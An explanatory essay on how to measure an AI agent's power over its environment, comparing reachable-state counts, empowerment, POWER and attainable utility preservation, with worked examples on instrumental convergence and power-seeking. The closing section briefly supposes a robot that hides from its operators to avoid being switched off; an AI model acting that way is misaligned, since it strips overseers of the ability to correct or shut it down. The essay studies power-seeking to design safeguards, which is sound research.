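# Measuring an AI agent's power over the states of its environment

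## What is being measured, and when is a measure of power empty?

An agent has power over its environment to the extent that it can bring about different futures. Political scientists have long debated power, mostly the power of some people over others. AI researchers took up the idea because they worry that capable AI agents may gain power as a means to whatever else they pursue, and nobody can prove or test that claim without first defining power. They want to assign a number to each situation an agent could be in, with higher numbers where the agent can do more. A robot locked in a cupboard should score lower than the same robot free to move around the house.

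Some measures of power count, exactly or approximately, the states an agent can reach. The best known of these, empowerment, is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into what it later observes. Other measures average over goals. POWER, for example, is roughly how well the agent could do on average if given a random goal. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a way to see what these measures have in common. Its definition is "To have power is to retain the ability to make outcomes different", and it takes the whole set of futures an agent can induce as the basic object. POWER and empowerment are then two ways to reduce that set to a single number. Any such reduction loses information about the set, and which information is lost depends on the measure.

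### The vocabulary

Most of this work uses a Markov decision process, a model in which time moves in steps and the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, at whatever level of detail the model uses. For example, a robot might be in a hallway or a kitchen, and a vase on the kitchen floor might be whole or broken. If the model includes nothing else, it has four states. An action is something the agent can do at a step. The robot can stay put, cross to the other room, or push the vase over, which has no effect from the hallway. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. With three actions in each of four states, there are 3⁴, or 81, policies.

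A state is reachable if at least one policy available to the agent leads to it with positive probability. The number of reachable states depends on the horizon, which is the number of steps ahead a measure covers. If the robot starts in the hallway with the vase whole, it can be in two states within one step, since it can stay or cross. Two steps add the kitchen with a broken vase, and three steps add the hallway with a broken vase, for a total of four. Once the vase is broken, only two states remain reachable however long the horizon, because the robot cannot mend the vase. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which introduced POWER, also uses a vase example, in which breaking the vase immediately can only reduce the agent's options.

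Positive probability is a weak requirement, met both by states the agent can reach at will and by states that some policy reaches only one time in a billion.

The description so far leaves out the agent's goal. A reward function adds it by assigning a number to each state, with higher numbers for states that serve the goal better. An owner who wants the robot in the kitchen could assign 1 to the two kitchen states and 0 to the rest. An owner who cares about the vase would instead assign 1 to the two states in which it is whole. Changing the reward function doesn't change the house or the robot. Turner and colleagues define the environment by its states, actions and odds alone, so that they can hold it fixed and vary the goal.

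The discount rate, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, settles how much later rewards count. The value of a policy is the sum it can expect of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the starting state and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight, and at γ = 0.5 about a tenth of one per cent. An optimal policy is one with the highest value for the reward function in question. So a horizon cuts the future off at a fixed point, while a discount rate lets it fade.

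Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, instead uses decision trees, in which some branchings are choices, others are chance events, and every path ends in an outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes, so the agent's options are a set of lotteries. This shows more plainly than talk of reachable states that, where chance plays a part, the agent controls which lottery it faces but not which outcome it then gets. A roulette player, for example, can choose to bet on red or black but has no control over where the ball lands.

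### Having power, seeking it and using it

An agent can have power without using it. Turner and colleagues adopt what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A disposition is a property, such as fragility, that a thing can have without displaying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares a glass, which may be fragile when it is not broken, to a person, who may be able to raise her arm when she is not raising it. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the example of a vase that is fragile even when it is packed safely in bubble wrap with nobody near to hit it.

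The ancient Megarian school opposed this view. Aristotle reports in *Metaphysics* that they held that a thing can act only when it is acting, so a man who is not building cannot build. He replies that to be a builder is to be able to build. On the Megarian view, a builder would stop being one whenever he put down his tools. Since nobody has such an art without having learnt it, he would seemingly have to learn it again before he resumed building.

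Ability can be specific or general, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trained tennis player standing at the service line with ball and racquet, who has the specific ability to serve, and an equally trained player miles from any court with no racquet, who has only the general ability. A state is a complete description, so it includes whether the player has a racquet, and a measure that scores states therefore tends to capture specific ability. The distinction is less clear over a long horizon. If the second player can drive to a court and borrow a racquet, then she can reach a serve from her current state, some hundreds of steps later. The encyclopedia also separates abilities, which belong to agents, from affordances, which are possibilities for action that surroundings offer, such as the walkability of a trail.

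An agent can get what it wants without having power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) examines this distinction as drawn by the political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding. Barry defines power as a person's ability to change outcomes, in the direction he desires, from what they would otherwise have been, and luck as the probability of getting what one wants without trying. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. That seems right, but Dowding extends the idea to capitalists, whom he calls systematically lucky because governments serve their interests without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund object that governments depend for re-election on how businesses behave, so capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on business as usual. This is a serious objection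 to any measure that counts only interventions, because an agent whose position already turns events in its favor may never need to intervene.

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions. One action seeks at least as much power as another if the states it leads to have at least as much power on average. The agent's motive doesn't matter, so a robot that accidentally moves out of an open cupboard has taken a more power-seeking action than staying inside. The agent also doesn't need to end up with more power than it had before. A prisoner who must choose between two cells and picks the one with a door to the yard has taken the more power-seeking action, even though he had more freedom before his arrest.

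Using power often reduces it. A person who puts her savings into a house gives up many possible futures for one, and may be happy with the choice.

Having power and seeking it are harder to separate than this suggests. When Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) gave a short talk on power, a listener, Rob Miles, asked whether an agent shut in a box already has the power available outside if it has a good plan for getting out. Turner called this "the big issue" with defining power by the best the agent could do. An agent with consistent beliefs about its future should not expect to gain power in that sense, because whatever it foresees gaining already counts toward its power. It gains power when something surprises it, such as someone opening a box it had thought too hard to escape.

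### Useful for something, useful for most things

An action is instrumental to a goal when it helps to achieve that goal, and convergently instrumental when it helps to achieve most goals in a stated class. Buying a bus ticket to Leeds is useful for little except getting to Leeds, whereas acquiring money is useful for many other goals too. Tarsney lists the usual candidates for convergently instrumental actions, including acquiring resources and information, keeping one's options open and, most obviously, staying alive, since a dead agent cannot act.

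Every action helps with some goal, if only the goal of reaching the state it leads to. Pushing the vase over, for example, is instrumental for someone who wants shards. So we learn nothing about an action from the fact that it is instrumental to some goal. We do learn something if it helps with most goals, provided that whoever makes the claim has specified which goals are included and how to count them.

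Even a good measure of power bears only on how useful power would be to an agent, and what the agent will seek also depends on everything else it cares about. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in the best-known statement of instrumental convergence, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second from the first. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. He adds that even Goal Pursuit does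 not settle how much power an agent would seek, or how much it would harm others to get it.

### The two-halls example

The measures are easier to compare in a small environment. The one used here is adapted from an example in Turner and colleagues' appendix on suboptimal agents.

An agent stands at a fork between two halls. The left hall has two labelled doors, which lead to two different rooms. The right hall has a million unlabelled doors. One leads to a third room, one to a fourth, and the remaining 999,998 to a fifth. The agent cannot return to the fork after entering a hall, or leave a room after entering it. A plain count of reachable rooms therefore gives two for the left hall, three for the right hall and five for the fork.

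Each door always opens on the same room, so chance plays no part in this layout. A policy that goes right at the fork and opens the one door to the third room is certain to get the agent there, but the agent has no way to tell which door that is. Turner and colleagues, whose version has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions instead of a million doors, compare the case to a lottery. Some policy has the reader choose the winning ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win.

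The trouble also arises outside toy environments. In his talk, TurnTrout imagined a person facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot him. Human brains are not secure systems, he argued, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate everyone watching. An optimal policy would start with those twitches and then pursue its goal, whatever that was. A measure based on optimal policies would therefore rate the person as quite powerful, even though nearly anyone would call him helpless.

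This kind of luck comes from ignorance, unlike the luck of rolling a die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense, but lacked the control that an intentional ability requires. No amount of knowledge would give the roller that control, but a note identifying the right door would give it to someone choosing between the doors. The definition of a reachable state does not distinguish between the die, the unlabelled doors and a labelled door.

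### Four ways a measure can fail

A measure is empty when it draws no useful distinctions, and a measure can also mislead by drawing the wrong ones. Four failures recur.

1. It credits every state or action alike. A test that asked only whether an action serves some goal or other would pass them all, the smashing of the vase included.
2. It is true by definition. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's remark that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and if "power" simply meant whatever is useful, the discovery that agents benefit from it would be no discovery.
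3. It credits outcomes that the agent could reach only by luck, such as the third room behind its one unmarked door.
4. It is so strict that it records only what the agent actually does, which is the Megarian mistake over again. A researcher who strikes out the lucky outcomes, then the unlikely ones, then the ones the agent would not have chosen, ends up giving an agent at the fork power over exactly one room, the one it is going to enter.

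## Can power be measured by the number of states an agent can bring about?

The simplest measure of power is the number of states an agent can reach. This works fairly well in an environment without chance. If doors always open and robots always move as intended, a robot that can reach nine rooms has more options than one that can reach three.

When outcomes depend on chance, an agent may be able to reach a state without being able to bring it about. For example, a machine might have two buttons and eight lamps, with either button lighting one lamp at random. An agent using it can reach eight states, since each lamp has a positive probability of lighting, but it can't influence which one lights. With an ordinary switch that turns a single lamp on or off, the agent can reach only two states, but it can choose between them. Counting reachable states therefore scores the machine four times higher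 than the switch, even though only the switch lets the agent choose the outcome.

A stricter test of what counts as reachable doesn't solve this. If we require a probability of at least 10%, all eight lamps still pass, at 12.5% each, but if we require 95%, a switch that works nine times in ten reaches nothing. The count leaves out the degree to which the agent's choice affects what happens.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed using information theory to measure an agent's control over its environment, and called this measure empowerment. They argued that an agent with a hundred actions has no control if all of them seem to it to have the same result, while an agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart can choose between two futures.

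### Building the measure

The first ingredient is entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of outcome s, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 bits when the outcome is certain, about 0.47 bits for a lamp that is on 90% of the time, 1 bit for a fair coin, and 3 bits for a random choice among eight lamps.

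Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the action reduces this uncertainty:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once we know which action the agent took. For the eight-lamp machine, we start with 3 bits of uncertainty and still have 3 after learning which button the agent pressed, so the mutual information is 0. For a reliable switch that the agent turns on half the time, we start with 1 bit and end with none, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

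Mutual information depends on the agent's habits. If someone always leaves the lamp on, her choices carry no information, even though the switch works perfectly. To remove the effect of habit, we take the highest mutual information that any mix of actions could give. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity and use it to describe how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. Here the agent's actions are the signal sent, and what happens afterwards is the signal received.

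Empowerment applies this to a sequence of n actions. For an agent starting in state s, it is

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; S after n steps)

where the maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. The outcome S can be the agent's sensor reading or the state itself, depending on what we want to know.

The agent never has to behave in the way that achieves the maximum. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that the measure concerns what the agent could do to the world, not what it does. This avoids the Megarian mistake of thinking that an agent has a power only while using it. The paper also requires that the probabilities come from setting the action freely, as in an experiment. Carrying an umbrella mostly on wet days creates a strong correlation between umbrellas and rain, but it gives no power over the weather.

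### The two halls

In a deterministic world, the action determines the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and its maximum for N possible outcomes is log₂ N. Empowerment in such a world is therefore the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart.

The left hall in the two-halls example therefore scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the right hall scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. At a horizon of one step, the fork scores 1 bit because the agent can reach only the two halls. At two steps, it scores log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits because the agent can reach any of the five rooms. Every room scores 0 because the agent can't leave. An agent that cared only about empowerment would have no reason to open a door, whatever was behind it. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximizes empowerment won't seek out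 a goal state where its empowerment would be low.

The right hall reaches 1.58 bits only if the agent opens the single door to the third room a third of the time, opens the single door to the fourth room another third, and spreads the rest over the other 999,998 doors. If it picked doors blindly, it would almost always end up in the fifth room, and its choice would carry only about 0.00004 bits. The maximum is calculated as if the agent can pick out the two special doors, so in this form empowerment, like the count of states, includes rooms the agent might reach only by luck.

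Salge and colleagues also describe a variant, context-free empowerment, for an agent that doesn't know what state the world is in. It averages the probabilities over all the states the world might be in before finding the maximum. The doors in the right hall are unlabelled, so they all offer such an agent the same odds, and the hall scores 0 bits. The left hall, with its labels, still scores 1 bit, so the ranking reverses and now agrees with common sense. On average, knowing the current state never lowers empowerment. But the variant doesn't account for other limits on an agent, such as a lack of skill or time.

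Neither version accounts for whether the outcomes matter. Being able to choose between two shades of beige scores the same as being able to choose whether someone lives or dies. Turner and colleagues, whose measure averages over goals instead, give other counterexamples to empowerment.

### A switch that works 90% of the time

Suppose a lamp obeys its switch nine times in ten and does the opposite the tenth time. Whichever position the agent chooses, the uncertainty that remains is

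−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The lamp's total entropy is at most 1 bit, which it reaches if the agent chooses "on" half the time. The switch therefore gives the agent 1 − 0.47 ≈ 0.53 bits of empowerment. The mutual information is only 0.36 bits for an agent that chooses "on" 80% of the time, which is why the definition takes the maximum.

The count of reachable states is two no matter how unreliable the switch is. Empowerment falls from 1 bit for a perfect switch to 0.92 at 99% reliability, 0.53 at 90%, 0.03 at 60% and 0 at 50%, where the switch has no effect on the state. Below 50% it rises again, reaching 1 bit for a switch that always does the opposite, because the agent can still get the state it wants by using the switch backwards.

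The 0.53 is a number of bits, not the agent's chance of getting the result it wants, which is 90%. In telecommunications, it means that a sender who builds in enough redundancy can get roughly 53 bits, with very few errors, through 100 uses of a line that transmits each bit correctly 90% of the time. An agent that flips a switch once can't spread a message over many uses, so it's less clear what half a bit of power means in its case.

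### Computing it

For that switch, the best mix is half and half, by symmetry. Usually the best mix isn't obvious. Suppose the lamp is off and the button is sticky, so that pressing it lights the lamp nine times in ten, while leaving it alone always keeps the lamp off. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm (1972) finds the best mix by repeated adjustment.

1. Give every action the same weight, here 50% each.
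2. Score each action by how far its outcomes differ from the average outcome under the current mix. The score for action a is the sum over outcomes of p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/p(s)].
3. Multiply each action's weight by 2 to the power of its score, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat until the result stops changing.

In the first round, the lamp comes on 45% of the time. Pressing the button scores 0.65 bits, and leaving it alone scores 0.86 because its result is certain. The new weights are 46.4% for pressing and 53.6% for leaving it alone. The mutual information rises from 0.758 to 0.763 bits, which already matches the true maximum to three decimal places. Further rounds lower the weight on pressing to 45.6%. Although the button and the earlier switch can each fail one time in ten, the button gives the agent more power because leaving it alone always results in darkness.

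The algorithm is hard to scale because it has to score every sequence of actions. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps, nearly ten million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few short sequences that add most to empowerment, then extends those from where they end. Another shortcut is to try only a sample of the sequences. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) uses sampling in a deterministic, Minecraft-like world of blocks that the agent can rearrange. With no goal except empowerment, the agent reshaped its surroundings, and agents with different bodies produced recognizably different worlds.

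In a continuous world, an agent's empowerment can be infinite. If the agent can set a dial to any real number and read it back perfectly, it can store unlimited information in the dial. To get a finite value, the modeller has to assume some noise or round the numbers. But rounding can make an agent's power seem to vary between places that are actually alike. Suppose an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to the nearest whole number. In one step it can reach two rounded positions from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, so it seems to have more power at 1.5, even though the line is the same at both points.

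### Influence the agent can't sense

Klyubin and colleagues tested their measure, empowerment, on an endless grid of squares. At each step the agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay put, and it senses its own position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares, or 61 in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits wherever it stands.

They then put a box on one square. If the box can't move, it blocks some routes, and the score near it drops to as low as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, the score depends on what the agent senses. An agent that senses only its own position still scores 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. An agent that also senses the box's position scores up to 7.79 bits close to it, because it can bring about roughly 221 distinguishable combinations of its own position and the box's. Both agents can make the same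 changes to the world, but the second can tell more of the results apart.

Measuring outcomes by the agent's sensor readings makes sense if the aim is to guide a robot's behavior, which was the original purpose. A robot has little use for influence it can't detect, and it can work out its own empowerment from what it senses. The approach makes much less sense if other people want to know how much the agent could do to them. A factory that dumps waste into a river has power over the river whether or not it tests the water. To measure that kind of power, the formula should use the state as the outcome instead of the sensor reading, and the agent that can't see the box would then score 7.79 bits too.

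### How far ahead to look

In a second experiment, Klyubin and colleagues used a maze of 100 squares and an agent that senses its position, and computed empowerment for every square at four horizons. The number in brackets is how many squares the agent can reach.

| Steps ahead | Lowest score in the maze | Highest score in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 bits (2) | 2.32 bits (5) |
| 2 | 1.58 bits (3) | 3.70 bits (13) |
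| 5 | 3.46 bits (11) | 5.52 bits (46) |
| 10 | 4.50 bits (about 23) | 6.41 bits (85) |

Squares with high ten-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. This is useful because an agent can find its empowerment by looking only at its surroundings, whereas the average distance depends on the whole maze. But the correlation holds only where the distant parts of a world resemble the nearby parts. On the grid with the pushable box, an agent more than five steps from the box has the same five-step empowerment as it would if the box didn't exist.

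Empowerment can fail to distinguish between positions when the horizon is very short or very long. At one step, an agent in the middle of a small locked room scores the same as one in an open field, as long as no wall is right beside it. At 100 steps, Salge and colleagues point out, the agent could get from any square of the maze to any other, so every square would score log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since beings who can do and know everything have no reason to prefer one place to another. A sensor that records every past action has a similar effect, because every sequence of actions then leads to a different reading. They left the right level of power and resolution as an open research question, so anyone who reports an empowerment score has to report the horizon with it.

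### Plans and reactions

In these experiments the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. This doesn't reduce its influence in a deterministic world, because it can foresee what will happen, but it can reduce it greatly when chance is involved. Suppose someone tosses a coin and the agent may then turn it over. If the agent has to decide before the toss, it has no influence over which face ends up on top, because heads and tails are equally likely whether or not it turns the coin over. Its empowerment is then 0 bits. If the agent can look at the coin first, it can choose either face, so its empowerment should be 1 bit.

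Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, show how this affects a robot's behavior. In their "Windy Bridge" world, a three-step bridge over water joins a narrow strip of land to a large open area. Gusts of wind sometimes push the robot onto a random neighboring square, and if it falls into the water it can no longer affect anything. Empowerment calculated from fixed sequences fell towards the middle of the bridge, because many of the sequences ended in the water. A robot that always moved towards higher empowerment would therefore have stayed on the narrow strip. When they used policies that could correct for the wind, the score rose all the way across. The two versions gave the same scores without wind, and the gap between them grew as the wind got stronger.

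Their new version, process empowerment, has a serious drawback. It measures how much information the actions and intermediate observations together carry about the final observation, so, as they acknowledge, it includes the effects of noise. Consider an agent that can watch the coin land but can't touch it. It can predict the final face exactly from the face it sees after the toss, so it scores 1 bit, the same as the agent that can turn the coin over. The eight-lamp machine raised the same problem. Tiomkin and colleagues suggest a stricter version that would leave the earlier observations out of the logarithm, but they have no ready algorithm for it.

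One could instead treat each whole policy as a single action and measure how much information the choice of policy gives about the outcome. The agent that can turn the coin has one policy that always ends in heads and another that always ends in tails, so it gets 1 bit, while the agent that can only watch gets 0. This means searching a longer list, since there are more policies than fixed sequences of actions. Even the coin example has four policies for two fixed choices.

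### Influencing and being influenced

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, take another route, building on earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy. They use directed information, which adds up the influence of actions on observations step by step:

I(A → O) = I(A₁; O₁) + I(A₁, A₂; O₂ | O₁) + …

Each term measures how much information the actions so far add about the next observation, given the earlier observations. Empowerment is the maximum of this sum over a set of possible agents, including agents that react to what they observe. Restricting the set, for example to agents with limited memory, can lower the score but not raise it. The agent that only watches the coin now scores 0, because the first observation already reveals the second.

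However, an agent that decides blindly whether to turn the coin scores 1 bit. Its decision determines whether the second face differs from the first, even though it can't choose which face ends up on top. So directed information measures an agent's influence over the course of events, not its ability to choose the final state. For the same reason, the measure doesn't quite contain the 2005 definition as a special case, although Abel and colleagues claim it does. The two match for fixed sequences of actions only if the older definition includes every observation along the way, not just the last.

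The same formula can be applied in the other direction, from observations to actions. Abel and colleagues call this quantity plasticity, or how much an agent's observations influence its actions. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker and each sees only the other's moves, Alice's influence on Bob is Bob's plasticity. Oddly, an agent has no plasticity in a deterministic environment, however closely it responds to what it observes, because its earlier actions already determine every observation.

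The paper's main theorem limits the sum of an agent's empowerment (how much it influences its environment) and its plasticity (how much its environment influences it). Over the same stretch of time, this sum can't exceed the information the agent's actions could carry or the information its observations could carry, whichever is smaller. For example, over ten steps with two possible actions and two possible observations at each, either series can carry at most 10 bits, so an agent with 7 bits of empowerment can have at most 3 bits of plasticity.

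To illustrate this, they describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at the far left, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can only learn from it. In the room at the far right, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can learn nothing from the light. In the rooms between, the mouse's control gradually increases from left to right, and the amount it can learn decreases. The mouse can move between rooms, so it can learn for a while and exert control later, but it can't maximize both at once.

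The theorem limits how much influence and learning a single way of behaving can combine. It doesn't show that a powerful agent must be a poor learner, because it applies to one agent with one fixed way of behaving and so leaves out the maximum over ways of behaving that made empowerment a measure of ability. Without that maximum, a mouse that lives beside the working lever and never pulls it has no empowerment, which repeats the Megarian mistake of treating an unused ability as no ability. A mouse in the middle of the corridor can still head for either end until it picks one.

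## Can power be measured by how well an agent could do across many goals?

Unlike empowerment, the POWER measure that Turner and colleagues propose accounts for the goals an agent might have. It scores a state by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many goals. Most goals are harder to pursue from a prison cell than from outside it, so a prisoner's state scores low.

### From goals to a number

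Let V*(s) be the value of an optimal policy from state s under reward function R. Turner and colleagues find two faults in the obvious measure of power, which is the average of V*(s) over many reward functions. It includes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot change. It also tends to grow without limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1. An agent that gets a reward of 0.5 at every step has a value of 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, although its situation is the same each time.

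POWER corrects both faults:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the fraction at the front rescales them to add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards the agent can expect from the next step onwards, on the same scale as the rewards. For the agent that gets 0.5 at every step, POWER is 0.5 at every discount rate. At γ = 0.9, for example, the calculation is (5 − 0.5) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.5.

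To calculate POWER, we draw a goal, find the best policy for that goal, and then average the results across goals. The order matters because if we averaged the goals first, every state would have the same expected reward and no policy would beat any other. We calculate POWER as if the agent learns its goal and then acts on it, so a state scores well if it is a good place to be whatever the goal turns out to be. The agent doesn't need to have any of these goals.

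### Scoring the two halls

Suppose we draw the reward for each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets whatever reward that state happens to have, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose permanently between k states gets the best of k draws. All k draws fall below x with probability xᵏ, so the expected value of the best one is

∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

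That gives 2/3 for two choices and 3/4 for three. In the two-halls example the scores are as follows.

| Position | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five rooms | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Left hall (two rooms) | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Right hall (three rooms) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| Fork (five rooms), looking far enough ahead | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 2.32 bits |

The scores for the rooms and halls are the same at every discount rate γ, because the agent's next move is its last, but the fork's score depends on γ. When γ is close to 0, only the choice of hall at the next step matters, so the fork's POWER is close to 2/3, the average for the better of two draws. As γ approaches 1, the time spent in the hall stops mattering and the score approaches 5/6.

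Both measures rank these positions in the same order but space them differently. The second room adds about 0.17 to POWER and the hundredth adds about 0.0001, whereas empowerment rises by one bit every time the number of rooms doubles. Turner and colleagues prove that no state can have more POWER than the expected reward of the best state in the environment. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and stay there. With uniform rewards, an agent that can choose among a million states is within a millionth of the maximum possible score of 1, so doubling its options would barely increase its POWER.

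As with empowerment, the right hall's lead depends on the agent finding the single doors to the third and fourth rooms, though Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER for imperfect agents. The figures also depend on how we draw the rewards. If we treat every state alike, POWER, like empowerment, doesn't reflect how much the outcomes matter.

### Choices that don't last

Some choices are only temporary. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can stay in its present state or visit a second one, from which it must return immediately. An agent that prefers the first state can stay there indefinitely, but one that prefers the second can be there only every other step.

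To find her POWER, we can separate the odd steps from the even ones. At odd steps she is wherever she prefers, which is worth 2/3 on average. At even steps she is on the surface whatever her goal, which is worth 1/2. Even steps come one step later than odd ones, so they have γ times the weight, and

POWER = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

This is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted swimmer, 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and 0.59 at γ = 0.9, and it falls towards 7/12 ≈ 0.58 as γ approaches 1. Her score always lies between that of a dead end and that of a permanent choice between two states. Empowerment does not distinguish her situation from the permanent choice. She can be in either place after any number of steps, so her empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon, the same as for an agent in the left hall.

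Turner and colleagues use two further cases to argue that POWER is the better measure of control over the future. In the first, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is an odd or even number of steps, so it never settles on a long-run value. One example is a courier who has to return to the depot after each trip to one of two towns. His empowerment is 1 bit after an odd number of steps, when he can be in either town, and 0 after an even number, when he is always at the depot. His POWER settles at 7/12, the same as the swimmer's, because it depends on every step instead of only the last.

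The second case compares two environments that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path. In a small version, a traveller takes a train to one of two cities and then another to one of two seaside towns, where she stays. On the first network each city has a line to a different town, and on the second each city has lines to both towns. On either network she can be in either city after one step and either town after two, so her empowerment is always 1 bit. But if she wants to see one city and then settle in the town that the first network connects only to the other city, she can do both only on the second network.

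POWER is higher on the second network, where she can pick the best city and the best town separately and scores 2/3. On the first she has to choose between two fixed pairs, each with one city and one town. At γ = 0.5 the city and the town count equally, so her score is the expected value of the higher of two averages, each of two draws, which is 37/60, or about 0.62.

These cases count against the usual form of empowerment, which measures information about the final state, but not against information theory in general. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be adjusted, perhaps by measuring how much an agent's actions reveal about its whole path. That would give the traveller 1 bit on the first network and 2 bits on the second. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner also objects that empowerment can jump when we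 change an arbitrary horizon. POWER also requires choosing a time scale, through γ, but it changes smoothly as γ does.

POWER also has a version of the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" problem. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER can differ by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A far-sighted agent's POWER therefore changes little when it makes a move it can quickly undo, but it can fall a lot when the move is irreversible. For example, leaving the fork for the left hall lowers the agent's POWER from about 0.83 to 0.67.

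### Penalizing changes in what an agent could do

Designers might use this measure to limit the damage an agent does when they have given it the wrong goal. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine because nobody thought to forbid it, correcting the robot's goal afterwards won't repair the machine. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method that gives the agent its main task and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other, auxiliary goals.

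For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value the agent could achieve by taking action a in state s and acting optimally for that goal afterwards. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty for an action adds up the differences it makes:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The designers divide this by a scale, such as the total value the agent could achieve after doing nothing:

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

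The agent then maximizes its main reward minus the scaled penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and a shortcut would change these values to 4 and 8. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 16, so at λ = 0.67 the shortcut reduces the agent's reward by about 0.34. If the shortcut changed the values to 4 and 12 instead, their average would stay at 8 but the penalty would rise to 12. AUP and POWER both use optimal values for many goals, but AUP also detects changes that cancel out in an average.

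Penalizing an agent for gaining abilities, as well as for losing them, can discourage it from evading correction. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that will be switched off if it does nothing. Hiding from its operators would leave it better able to pursue almost any goal than being switched off would. A penalty for losses alone would not count this gain, so it would not discourage the robot from hiding, which would make it harder to correct.

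The researchers tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but the direct route pushes a crate into a corner, where it is stuck for good. The agent's reward doesn't depend on the crate, but the researchers recorded a hidden penalty of 2 if the crate ended up in the corner. An ordinary learning agent took the direct route and pushed the crate into the corner. The AUP agent reached the goal without doing so. It used a λ of 0.67, a γ of 0.996 and 30 auxiliary goals, each made by giving every state a random reward.

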